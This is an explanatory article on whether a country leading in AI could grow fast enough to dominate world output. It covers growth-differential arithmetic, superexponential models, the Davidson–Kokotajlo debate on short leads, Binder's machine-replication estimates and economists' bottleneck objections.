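# Can a leading country outgrow the rest of the world fast enough to gain decisive technological and military dominance?

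## What would it mean for one country to outgrow the rest of the world?

A country outgrows the rest of the world when its economy grows so much faster than all the others combined that it ends up producing nearly all of the world's output. No country has ever done this. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make it possible, because a country whose machines do most of the work can add workers by building them, and the country that starts first might keep pulling away. Tom Davidson set out the idea in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the impact of AI. He called his conclusions tentative and noted that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

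A country's output, or gross domestic product (GDP), is the value of everything it produces in a year, and its share is its fraction of world output. The United States now has a share of roughly a quarter. The leader, meaning the country or bloc ahead in AI, can raise its share only by growing faster than the rest of the world. The growth differential is the leader's yearly growth rate minus that of the rest of the world. In Davidson's example, the American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both grow at the same rate, however fast, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

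Economists also express growth as a doubling time, the time an economy or a stock of machines takes to double. Davidson estimates that countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years in recent history, or about 2.3 percent growth a year. Some industries grow much faster. The research group Epoch AI found in *How fast could robot production scale up* that robot production now doubles about every three years on average.

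### General AI and the two explosions

The argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do, though some writers define the term more strictly or more loosely. Davidson means AI that automates both cognitive and physical work. Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of people never limits production. Others use looser definitions. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, mean AI that outperforms at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, require only that AI match people at most economically useful cognitive work.

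A country could have AGI in either of the weaker senses and still need people to lay cable, mine copper and repair machine tools. The growth Davidson describes also requires large numbers of capable robots, so evidence that AI will soon match people at desk work supports it less than it seems to.

The same distinction separates two kinds of runaway progress. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI, so that progress feeds on itself. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* tests whether one can start by considering whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the number of chips fixed, would make the algorithms at least twice as good. If so, the same chips can run twice as many digital researchers, who can then produce the next doubling, and so on until some other limit intervenes. Estimates from past research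 don't settle whether the returns are that high, but they suggest the feedback loop has a good chance of starting.

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe automated robot factories that build more and better robot factories, which do the same in turn. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, robots to take over the physical work next, and machines eventually to manufacture at the molecular scale. They measure the speed of growth, once robots do the building, by how long the number of robots takes to double. Because output includes steel and houses as well as software, a country leading the intelligence explosion can greatly raise its share of world output only if its lead carries over into physical production. How fast physical production could grow is a separate, disputed question.

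### The arithmetic of a steady lead

If the leader's share of world output is s, the ratio of its output to that of all other countries combined is s/(1 − s). This is the share written as odds, so a share of 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3, and a share of 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1. If the leader grows at a continuous rate g, the rest of the world grows at a rate h, and the differential d = g − h stays constant, the odds grow by a factor of e^(gt)/e^(ht) = e^(dt) over t years. The leader therefore reaches a target share after t = ln(target odds / starting odds) / d years.

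For a leader that starts with 25 percent of world output, the waiting times are as follows.

| Growth differential | Years to a 50% share | Years to a 90% share | Years to a 99% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 55 | 165 | 285 |
| 10 points a year | 11 | 33 | 57 |
| 30 points a year | 3.7 | 11 | 19 |

In the middle cell, the leader reaches 90 percent of world output by growing 10 percentage points faster than the rest of the world. The odds, meaning the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's, have to rise from 1:3 to 9:1, a 27-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 27 is about 3.3, and dividing that by 0.10 gives 33 years. For example, world output might start at 100 units, of which the leader has 25, with the leader growing at 13 percent a year and the other countries at 3 percent. After 33 years, the leader has about 1,800 units and the other countries have gone from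 75 to about 200. The other countries are nearly three times as rich as when they started, but their share of world output has fallen from three quarters to a tenth.

A country's share of world output rises only if its economy grows faster than the rest of the world's. If AI raised every country's growth to 30 percent a year, those shares would not change.

Only the first row of the table resembles ordinary history, and it shows why ordinary growth so rarely produces dominance. Growing two points a year faster than the rest of the world is a large advantage for a country at the technological frontier, and the leader would have to sustain it for 165 years to reach 90 percent of world output. Britain's average advantage was smaller. In the footnotes to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson puts Britain's share of world output at 1 percent in 1500 and 8 percent in 1900.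 The ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's therefore rose by a factor of about 8.6 over four centuries, which means Britain grew just over half a point a year faster. Some decades were much faster, but at that average pace a country with a quarter of world output would need about 200 years to reach half.

Countries such as Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century, but they did so while they were poorer. Catch-up growth, the faster growth open to a poorer country that adopts technology already developed elsewhere, slows as the gap closes, so it cannot take a country far past the leader. A country that is already ahead needs another source of faster growth. Davidson proposes superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The growth differential would then widen over time, and the constant-rate table would overstate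 the later waiting times.

### Size, technology and the power to coerce

To dominate the world, a country would need a technological lead and the power to coerce others, and producing most of the world's output guarantees neither. In 1820 China produced about a third of world output, but within a generation Britain, with a much smaller economy, had defeated it in war.

A technology gap is usually measured as the number of years a follower would need to be able to build what the leader can build now. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) treated this gap as the source of dominance and paid little attention to economic size. He argued that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one state could have taken over the world of thirty years earlier. For example, the arrival of iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by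 1860. He also pointed to colonialism, in which small, advanced nations regularly beat sprawling empires. Kokotajlo was arguing by analogy and said he was no historian, but his cases are enough to show that a country can have a technological lead without having a large share of the world economy.

A much larger economy does not always give a country the power to coerce, which is the ability to make another state accept what it would otherwise refuse. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this point in a letter that Davidson posted beneath the essay on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither because both can threaten nuclear escalation. A second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear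 attack, protects such states. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked the point, but replied that such a large economic advantage would bring a large technological one, which at some stage would probably let the leader remove that capability. That may be right, but it is a claim about particular weapons and defences, which growth calculations can neither confirm nor refute.

The conversion can also fail earlier. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), assumes that AGI, loosely defined as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, exists or is close. It argues that even then, building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state with AGI would first need to find valuable tasks that the systems could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and then turn the results into wealth, power and influence.

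### Two meanings of a decisive lead

The standard term for the most extreme outcome is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has this advantage when its "technological and other advantages" are large enough for "complete world domination". The definition concerns what the actor could do, and Kokotajlo remarks in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that an actor might be too cautious or too ethical to use its advantage, or might try and fail through bad luck.

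Sytsma coined a related term, decisive economic advantage, for a state of competition in which economic feedback makes an initial lead in AI, or in its use, self-reinforcing. It can begin well short of domination. Gaps in productivity and income widen, and the leader's constraints loosen while the follower's tighten. The lead is decisive when, barring a large outside shock, no policy available to the follower can restore the balance soon enough to matter strategically. This advantage is also a capacity, which Sytsma distinguishes from any political intent to use it.

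Bostrom's term thus refers to a level of advantage, while Sytsma's refers to a lead that keeps growing. On Sytsma's definition, a country could hold a decisive economic advantage while the gap was still modest, if the feedback was strong enough and the follower had no workable response. It could also leave its rival too far behind in income to catch up and still be unable to dominate it, for the reason Winter-Levy gives. Conversely, a state that suddenly acquired a weapon its rivals could not counter would have an advantage in Bostrom's sense without any economic feedback. Sytsma allows that economic dominance may follow from a strategic advantage or grow out of a small lead through feedback alone.

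The two economic measures also differ. Davidson uses shares of world output, while Sytsma models the gap in income per head between two blocs and classes cases where it reaches a hundredfold as severe. A hundredfold gap gives the leader 99 percent of the two blocs' combined output if it has half of their population, but about 81 percent if it has 4 percent of their population.

### How the question developed

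Early discussion of decisive strategic advantage centred on a single AI project that underwent an intelligence explosion and left everyone else behind. Critics replied that progress would more likely resemble the industrial revolution, continuous and spread across many competitors who trade with and steal from one another. In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo accepted this picture but argued that one project could still gain a decisive advantage. If AI brought an industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, he argued, the thirty-year lead that was once enough would shrink to between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that length are common among technology companies. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that one project would gain the ability to take over.

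In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the central argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared the competitors to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, its lead in time shrinks as overall progress speeds up. The correction weakened the case for a company more than the case for a country. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast Kokotajlo had started from, already agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily.

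Davidson's August 2025 essay shifted the question from a project's technology to the economic output of a country or bloc. He concluded that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. Sytsma's report, which RAND published in February 2026, replaced competing intuitions with a formal model of two blocs. The blocs converge under some assumptions, while the gap between them keeps widening under others.

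Davidson's case differs from the older ones because a country that outgrew the others would gain its position, in his words, "without acting aggressively towards other countries" and without breaking any international norm. Deterrence works by attaching a penalty to an act, such as crossing a border or launching a missile, and a rival whose share fell from a half to a tenth might never see the act it had prepared to punish. The route is peaceful only in this narrow sense, since Davidson expects that the leader would have to refuse trades that would make other countries, and itself, richer. He also sets aside the possibility that others would use force to stop it.

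Kokotajlo, commenting on LessWrong, thought an early leader could pull ahead even more easily than Davidson thought. But he wrote that the leader would at some point have to turn its economic advantage into control of the world's territory, or expand into space, because otherwise the rest of the world would eventually catch up.

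## Why might an early lead grow instead of staying the same?

A lead widens only if the leader grows faster than its rivals. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that after AGI, a larger economy could grow faster because of its size. A country could turn output into more workers, who would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. The larger economy would reach each growth rate first and pull away from a smaller one on the same path. He calls this the superexponential growth argument.

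### How machine labour could speed up growth

A country today can use its output to build factories and power stations, but not to produce more adult workers. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the acceleration of world growth over the last 10,000 years to a loop in which labour, capital and technology all increased as output rose. More food supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop weakened when people in richer societies began to have fewer children, and growth in output per head in the leading economies has been roughly constant for about 150 years. AGI could restore the loop by letting countries use their output to build machines that do the work of additional people.

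*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) models output after AGI as Y = A F(K, L + M), where A is technology, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, L is human labour and M is machines, meaning computing power and robots. Because M is added to L, machines can replace workers anywhere in the economy. A country can build as much K and M as it can pay for, so a fixed supply of people no longer limits output.

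This is not yet enough to make a lead grow. Suppose technology stands still, and doubling both capital and labour exactly doubles output. An economy twice as large can then build twice as many new machines each year, but it already has twice as many, so its percentage growth is the same. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that such an economy could still grow by more than 30 percent a year if AI workers were cheap enough. A country that jumped from 3 percent growth to 30 percent five years before its rival would roughly triple its size relative to that rival in those years, but the ratio would stop changing once the rival was also growing at 30 percent.

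For growth to accelerate, technology has to improve as the economy expands. Unlike a new machine, a new idea can be used by every factory at once. If an economy with twice the inputs also makes more discoveries, its output more than doubles, and its growth rate rises with its size. Erdil and Besiroglu write this as dY/dt ∝ Y^c, meaning that the output added each year is proportional to output raised to the power c. When c is 1, growth is exponential. When c is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

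This requires two numbers to sum to more than 1. The first is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines rises by 1 percent and technology does not change. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for the research number from earlier work on the American economy, which found that new ideas were getting steadily harder to find. The machine number then has to exceed 0.68. It would be 1 if a country could double its output by building a second copy of every factory, so the condition can hold even with considerable waste and congestion. Whether a real economy would meet it is disputed.

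### Two closed economies, one twice the size of the other

Davidson illustrates the argument with the equation Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times output, so it doubles when output doubles. This is the case c = 2. As t approaches T = 1/(kY0), the denominator shrinks towards zero and output goes to infinity.

Suppose two countries have the same k and no dealings with each other, and the larger starts with an output of 2 and the smaller with 1. The smaller starts at half the growth rate, so if the larger's output would become infinite at time T, the smaller's would at 2T. The ratio of the larger's output to the smaller's is (2 − x)/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of T that has passed. In the table, the larger country starts at 3 percent growth a year, so T is about 33 years.

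| Time | Larger: output | Larger: yearly growth | Smaller: output | Smaller: yearly growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3% | 1 | 1.5% | 2 |
| Half of T (17 years) | 4 | 6% | 1.33 | 2% | 3 |
| 0.9T (30 years) | 20 | 30% | 1.82 | 2.7% | 11 |
| 0.99T (33 years) | 200 | 300% | 1.98 | 3% | 101 |

The smaller country nearly doubles its output over the 33 years, and its growth rate doubles too, yet its share of the two countries' combined output falls from a third to about 1 percent. Most of the fall comes near the end. After 17 years, the larger country's output has only gone from two to three times the smaller's, so an observer at that point would see little sign of what was coming.

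No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation, which reaches infinity at time T, must stop being accurate before then. Something it leaves out, such as land, energy, ores or the time it takes to run an experiment, would start to hold production back. Economists who use such models generally accept this. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) includes a simulated economy that reaches infinity shortly after the plotted path ends, with the caveat that fixed factors would probably limit both output and new ideas eventually. The last row of the table is already close to the point where the equation fails, since the larger economy is doubling about every twelve weeks.

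Davidson's argument requires only that the leader grow about a hundredfold while growth is still accelerating, not that output become infinite. But how far ahead that would put the leader depends heavily on c, and c = 2 is a generous choice. With the research number at 0.32 and the machine number at 1, c is 1.32. If the larger country again starts at twice the size, a hundredfold expansion still widens its lead, but only to about 10 to 1, or 91 percent of combined output. To reach 101 to 1, the leader would have to grow about 3,500-fold. Starting from 3 percent growth, that would take nearly a century, instead of 33 years with c = 2, although a faster start after AGI would shorten both periods in proportion.

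### A lead in size and a lead in time

The smaller country in the table is always 33 years behind the larger one, but the ratio of their outputs rises from 2 to over 100. As the larger country's output approaches infinity, the smaller country's has just reached 2, which is where the larger one began 33 years earlier. The same pattern holds for Kokotajlo's two cars on the motorway.

This holds for any two closed economies that follow the same growth path, whatever its shape. If the leader is L years ahead, the follower's output today equals the leader's output L years ago, so the ratio of their outputs is the factor by which the leader has grown in the last L years.

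In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Davidson considers a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's. If both grow at today's 3 percent, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If growth accelerates until output doubles every two years and the rival stays 14 years behind, that lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large as its rival's and produces over 99 percent of their combined output. With a doubling time of five years, it would be only about seven times as large, and with ten years, less than three times. This is why Davidson says that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to dominate. The leader would reach 128 times its rival's size only after doubling every two years for the full 14 years.

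MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a different curve, on which output always stays finite. An economy's output is E(t) = e^(t^n), where n is greater than 1 and t is how far the economy has moved along the curve. If n were 1, growth would be exponential, and a leader one unit of time ahead would always be e, or about 2.7, times as large as the follower. If n is 2 and the leader is at t, the same lead makes it e^(t²) / e^((t − 1)²) = e^(2t − 1) times as large. That ratio grows from about 20 at t = 2 to about 8,100 at t = 5.

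The growth rate on this curve rises by the same amount in each unit of time, and output is finite at every date. A gentle but permanent acceleration is therefore enough to turn a fixed lead in time into an enormous lead in size. The weakness is again how much growth the larger figures require. The leader's output rises 20-fold between t = 1 and t = 2, which is perhaps imaginable, but about 26 billion-fold between t = 1 and t = 5. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer the curve as a toy example, and no country could expect the growth it gives by t = 5.

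Leads in AI are usually only months long, and a short lead needs much faster growth to have the same effect as a long one. If output doubles every two years, a country six months ahead is only 19 percent larger than its follower. For the same lead to make it a hundred times as large, output would have to double about every four weeks. Davidson thinks it plausible that both cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks at the limit of technology, but the leader would have to reach that limit before it lost its lead.

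### A small country six months ahead

In these examples the country that is ahead in time is also the larger one. A smaller country could be ahead instead, and Kokotajlo argued in the public exchange after Davidson's essay that being ahead in time matters more than size. He thought that China, or maybe even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead in the intelligence explosion, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

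His first version gave Israel a six-month lead and 5 percent of the world's computing power, while the United States had more than ten times Israel's share. He dropped it almost immediately because he thought the United States would use its extra computing power to catch up quickly. This concession is significant because computing power determines how many digital researchers a country can run, so a rival with far more of it advances faster and the lead shrinks.

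Kokotajlo then considered a scenario he called unlikely, in which Israel already has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and the United States needs six more months to get it. In those months Israel would convert its factories to make cheap and effective robots. It would sell drugs, software, films and consulting to the rest of the world, and spend the income on minerals and other materials. By the time American companies were converting their factories to build their first robots, Israel's advanced factories would be making advanced robots in large numbers. Kokotajlo expected the early leader to hold more than half of the world's economy, weighting each asset by its usefulness for further growth, before its rivals caught up in AI. It could then stop trading and outgrow everyone else.

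Davidson's equation would not produce this result, because if growth depends only on output, the smallest economy accelerates last. Kokotajlo's example needs a growth rate that depends mainly on how advanced a country's technology is. The curve from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* can illustrate this. Suppose a small country follows the same curve as the rest of the world but is one unit of time ahead, and at each point on the curve it has a two-hundredth of the output that the rest of the world has on reaching that point. The small country's output matches the rest of the world's just after t = 3. So a lead in time can make up for small size, but by then the small country's output has grown about 7,500-fold since t = 1.

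Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could be a very large advantage. He thought that in a scenario as fast as *AI 2027*, a forecast Kokotajlo co-wrote, it might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. But he doubted that the physical economy could keep up. He argued that software progress has to slow at some point, and that other countries would then get AI about as good as the leader's. The leader would need more than half of the world's useful physical capital by about that time, or the others would have comparable AI and more factories.

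Davidson's essay puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times its yearly output. Israel produces a little over half a trillion dollars a year, so by the same ratio it has about $2 trillion of capital. To match the rest of the world in six months, even if nobody else built anything, Israel would have to double its capital between seven and eight times, or once every three and a half weeks. Davidson expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI. He thought it hard to know whether the doubling time could fall below three months within a few months of the end of the software explosion. The calculation is somewhat unfair to Kokotajlo, because much of the $400 trillion is buildings and equipment that might matter little to a robot economy, and Israel could buy much of what it needed from abroad. But even if only a tenth of the rest of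 the world's capital counted, Israel would still need more than four doublings in six months.

Kokotajlo replied that the leader's software and industrial explosions would overlap rather than happen one after the other. He estimated a chance of between 5 and 50 percent that superintelligent AI could design and build something like self-replicating nanomachines within three months. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 percent.

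Davidson also asked why the gains should go to Israel at all. An Israeli AI company would do business with many more foreign firms than Israeli ones. Israel would outgrow the world only if the company could do so by itself, or if the company and the government had in effect merged and were directing the country's workers and factories together. Kokotajlo had imagined close cooperation between the two, but he also thought a company might manage it alone. Much of their disagreement depends on how fast robots can multiply in the first few months. Nobody has evidence on that, so the example is better read as a test of what it would take for a short lead to grow than as a forecast.

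### What has to hold for the gap to widen

The equations assume that nothing crosses a country's borders. If countries trade, the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc, and a leader that is smaller than the rest of the world combined could fall behind it. Ideas also cross borders, which shortens the lead as measured in years. In the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo considers a leader that makes 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public sources. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead through a period of much faster progress would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

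Both countries must also follow the same growth law. In Davidson's equation, the date at which output would become infinite depends on k multiplied by initial output, Y0, so a country half the size of the leader reaches that point first if its k is more than twice as large. The constant k covers everything that determines how much growth a country gets from its output, including how much it saves and how quickly it lets companies build. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that authoritarian states might expand their industry faster because they could reinvest more of their output or ignore environmental rules. A follower with such an advantage could overtake a larger leader, and its own lead would then grow.

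Finally, the acceleration has to last long enough, and the gap may close after it ends. Davidson accepts that a leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and that other countries would then catch up unless it had used its lead to claim new resources, for example in space. In his example of a leader 14 years ahead, the follower would be 128 times smaller when the leader stopped growing. If the follower kept doubling every two years towards the same limit, it would be about 11 times smaller after seven years and level after 14. If the lead were only six months, the follower would catch up six months after the leader stopped growing.

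## Could an AI economy grow fast enough?

In Davidson's example, a leader 14 years ahead produces 99 percent of the two countries' combined output only if output doubles at least every two years. That is about 41 percent growth a year, compared with 2.3 percent at the 30-year doubling time of recent history. No large economy has sustained anything close to that. Davidson's 2021 report notes that even China never sustained more than 10 percent a year while it was catching up. At 10 percent, output doubles in a little over seven years, so a 14-year lead would make the leader only about four times its rival's size.

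The 2021 report defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output doubles about every 2.6 years, and the same lead would make the leader about 39 times as large. A leader could outgrow the world at lower rates, but this would take decades, and its rivals would have to keep growing slowly throughout.

### The case for explosive growth in 2021

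Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that wanted to know whether economics gave it reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI this century. He concluded that it did not, for three reasons.

The first was the history of world growth, which took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a simple curve to world output since 10,000 BCE, and it shows output reaching infinity by 2047. Such curves typically imply growth of about 7 percent today, roughly double the actual rate. When Davidson anchored the forecast to actual recent growth, it put explosive growth about 40 years later.

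His second argument came from models that economists had built to explain the steady growth of the last century. Most of these models predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers, because output can be invested in more machine labour, which then produces more output. His third argument was that we know too little to rule out another rise in growth, since growth has risen greatly before, nobody is sure why, and 120 steady years are too short a record. The second argument is the strongest because it explains what would cause the growth, but it applies only if AI can do nearly everything people do.

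Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2100 at more than 30 percent, and the chance that explosive growth would follow at more than a third. Together these imply a chance of explosive growth of more than 10 percent, though elsewhere in the report he put his own figure at about 30 percent. The experts in the most comprehensive survey he could find were far more conservative, and all thought it 90 percent likely that output per head would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention AI.

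### How fast machines could build more machines

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses a different method and supports Davidson's later estimate that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. It draws on US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so the two estimates do not come from people with opposing views.

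He replaced human labour in the tables with robots and computer chips, which the economy also has to make. He then calculated that if all the industries put everything they made into expansion, they could together double in size roughly every year, using the production methods of 2017 and no new technology. Today, with no workers to staff extra factories, people consume about four fifths of output, and most investment only replaces what has worn out.

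Binder also varied the assumptions:

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| The automated economy reinvests everything | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| It reinvests only half of its output | 20 months |
| It burns no fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years |
| Today's whole economy, first doubling after AGI | Several years |

Growth is much slower in the last row because today's economy makes few autonomous robots and the machine tools needed to build them are scarce. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. The price of robots matters much less. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces one worker at $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would leave the growth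 rate almost unchanged.

Binder's yearly doubling is fast enough to meet Davidson's requirement, but it would not make a lead grow, because his calculation holds technology fixed. Binder estimates that a leader two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival. At the same pace, a leader six months ahead would produce only 41 percent more. He expects technology to improve within a few doublings, once AI minds vastly outnumber human ones, and growth to speed up as a result, but he can't test that with his tables.

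He also measures physical output instead of GDP, since prices would change too much for GDP to mean what it means now. Much of economists' case against explosive growth depends on those prices.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, reviewed Davidson's 2021 report and thought 30 percent growth very unlikely. He objected first to Davidson's historical argument that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, and so might do it again. Jones replied that the tenfold figure depends on a very uncertain ancient growth rate, and that the data show a rise of about 3 percentage points. Davidson conceded some of this but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss the growth that later occurred.

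At 30 percent growth a year, people would be about 700 times as rich after 25 years (Jones rounded this up to 1,000). By comparison, American income per head today is only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation. Jones found a burst of perhaps a decade more plausible. A decade could be enough if only the leading country grew this fast. If a country with a quarter of world output grew at 30 percent a year for ten years while the rest of the world grew at 3 percent, its share would reach 77 percent.

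His main objection was that the tasks machines do badly come to dominate the economy. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Machines like this made corn cheap, and agriculture fell from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30 percent a year for decades, yet American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster. Research has similar limits, because an AI that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for someone to build it.

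Jones and Davidson disagreed about how tight these bottlenecks are. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones calculated that income per head would rise by 50 percent, while Davidson calculated that output would quadruple. The standard formula shows where the difference comes from:

Y = (½a^ρ + ½b^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a and b are the output of the two halves of the economy, and ρ describes how well one can substitute for the other. A more negative ρ means a tighter bottleneck. If a and b both start at 1, Y also starts at 1. As a goes to infinity while b stays at 1, a^ρ goes to zero and Y rises toward a limit of 2^(−1/ρ). Davidson used ρ = −½, which gives a limit of 4. Jones's limit of 1.5 corresponds to a ρ of about −1.7.

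Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a still lower figure, a 19 percent rise in GDP, from a calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs. In this formula, that rise means a ρ of about −4. If only the leader gained, and it started with a quarter of world output, its share would reach 28 percent if its GDP rose by 19 percent, 33 percent if it rose by 50 percent and 57 percent if it quadrupled. The argument therefore depends heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured for an economy in which AI does half the work.

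Davidson replied that AI could keep moving into new areas that people still valued, such as medicine that greatly extended life. He added that world output per head could rise a hundredfold, from $10,000 to $1 million, if everyone consumed what some rich people already do. Jones answered that this would require poor countries to overcome corruption, conflict and weak property rights. This growth would also work against a leading country, since most of it would happen elsewhere.

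Binder replies that people can move to the tasks machines cannot do. If humans had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is a little over four doublings, so machines would still have to take over the last tasks for the leader to grow a hundredfold. He accepts that human services would become expensive relative to manufactured goods. He and Jones could therefore both be right, because a country might make 20 times as many machines while its GDP, at the new prices, rose far less. Weapons production depends more on how many machines the country can make, while its share of world output depends more on its GDP.

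In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey traces much of the wider disagreement to these bottlenecks, which economists also call weak links. His example is a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti. Coey considers it a good account of past automation, but doubts that it will persuade the optimists, because a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. Someone who expects AI to do every task will not accept evidence from machines that did only some. Benjamin Jones (2025) has since applied the bottleneck argument to science. In his model, the speed-up in a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold the field back.

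### Energy, construction and regulation

Binder notes that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in the cost of minerals would slow growth little. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and climate damage would limit the use of coal and gas before supplies did. An economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years to double. But this estimate uses production costs from 2017, which are a poor guide to an economy as large as the leader's in Davidson's example. That economy grows 128-fold and, unless machines became much more efficient, would need about 128 times as much electricity.

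AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction* argues that demand could also limit growth, since explosive growth would mean consuming massively more food, energy and housing while the population may be shrinking. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Countries would also have reason to reinvest whatever their people did not consume, to keep up with one another.

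Jones expected opposition as well as delay. Moving from horses to aircraft took airports, supply chains and new skills, and growth of 30 percent would require larger changes in much less time. Airlines and pilots would resist changes that made their aircraft and training less valuable, and doctors, lawyers and unionised government workers would also resist losing the value of their training. Davidson agreed that such resistance could delay growth significantly, but argued that one permissive region would be enough. If other regions didn't follow, its economy would come to dominate world output. This was an early version of the argument he made in 2025. Binder makes a similar point about American states and about China. Competition could therefore defeat a ban, but the permissive country might not be the leader in AI, and cautious rules in the leading country could give its rival time to overtake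 it.

### The newer models and forecasts

Recent models give results as far apart as Jones's and Davidson's. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes GATE, a simulation in which growth may pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Even Epoch AI's researchers were surprised by how quickly explosive growth arrived in the simulation. Growth this fast could still be brief, because an economy growing at 20 percent a year would complete Jones's one-off gain of 50 percent in a little over two years.

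Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two feedback loops. Progress in one area of research speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the economy takes less than six years to reach a singularity, the point where the equations give infinite output. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Whether the feedback loops are strong enough in the real economy is still an open empirical question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating a condition of this kind, with economic feedback, as future work.

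Most published forecasts are far lower. One of the lowest, described by MIT Sloan, comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He started from research suggesting that AI could replace or assist with about 20 percent of tasks in the American labour market, and assumed that firms could profitably use it for only a quarter of those. He estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percent and GDP by about 1.1 percent in total over ten years. Binder objects that this essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 capabilities. The objection is fair if the estimate is used as a forecast for AGI, though firms may still find more capable models unprofitable for some of the tasks they can do.

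*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects other predictions of how much AI will add to annual growth. Goldman Sachs predicts 1.5 percentage points, and the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek predict 2.8. Wachter and Wachter expect long-term growth of about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk. At that rate, output would double in about ten years.

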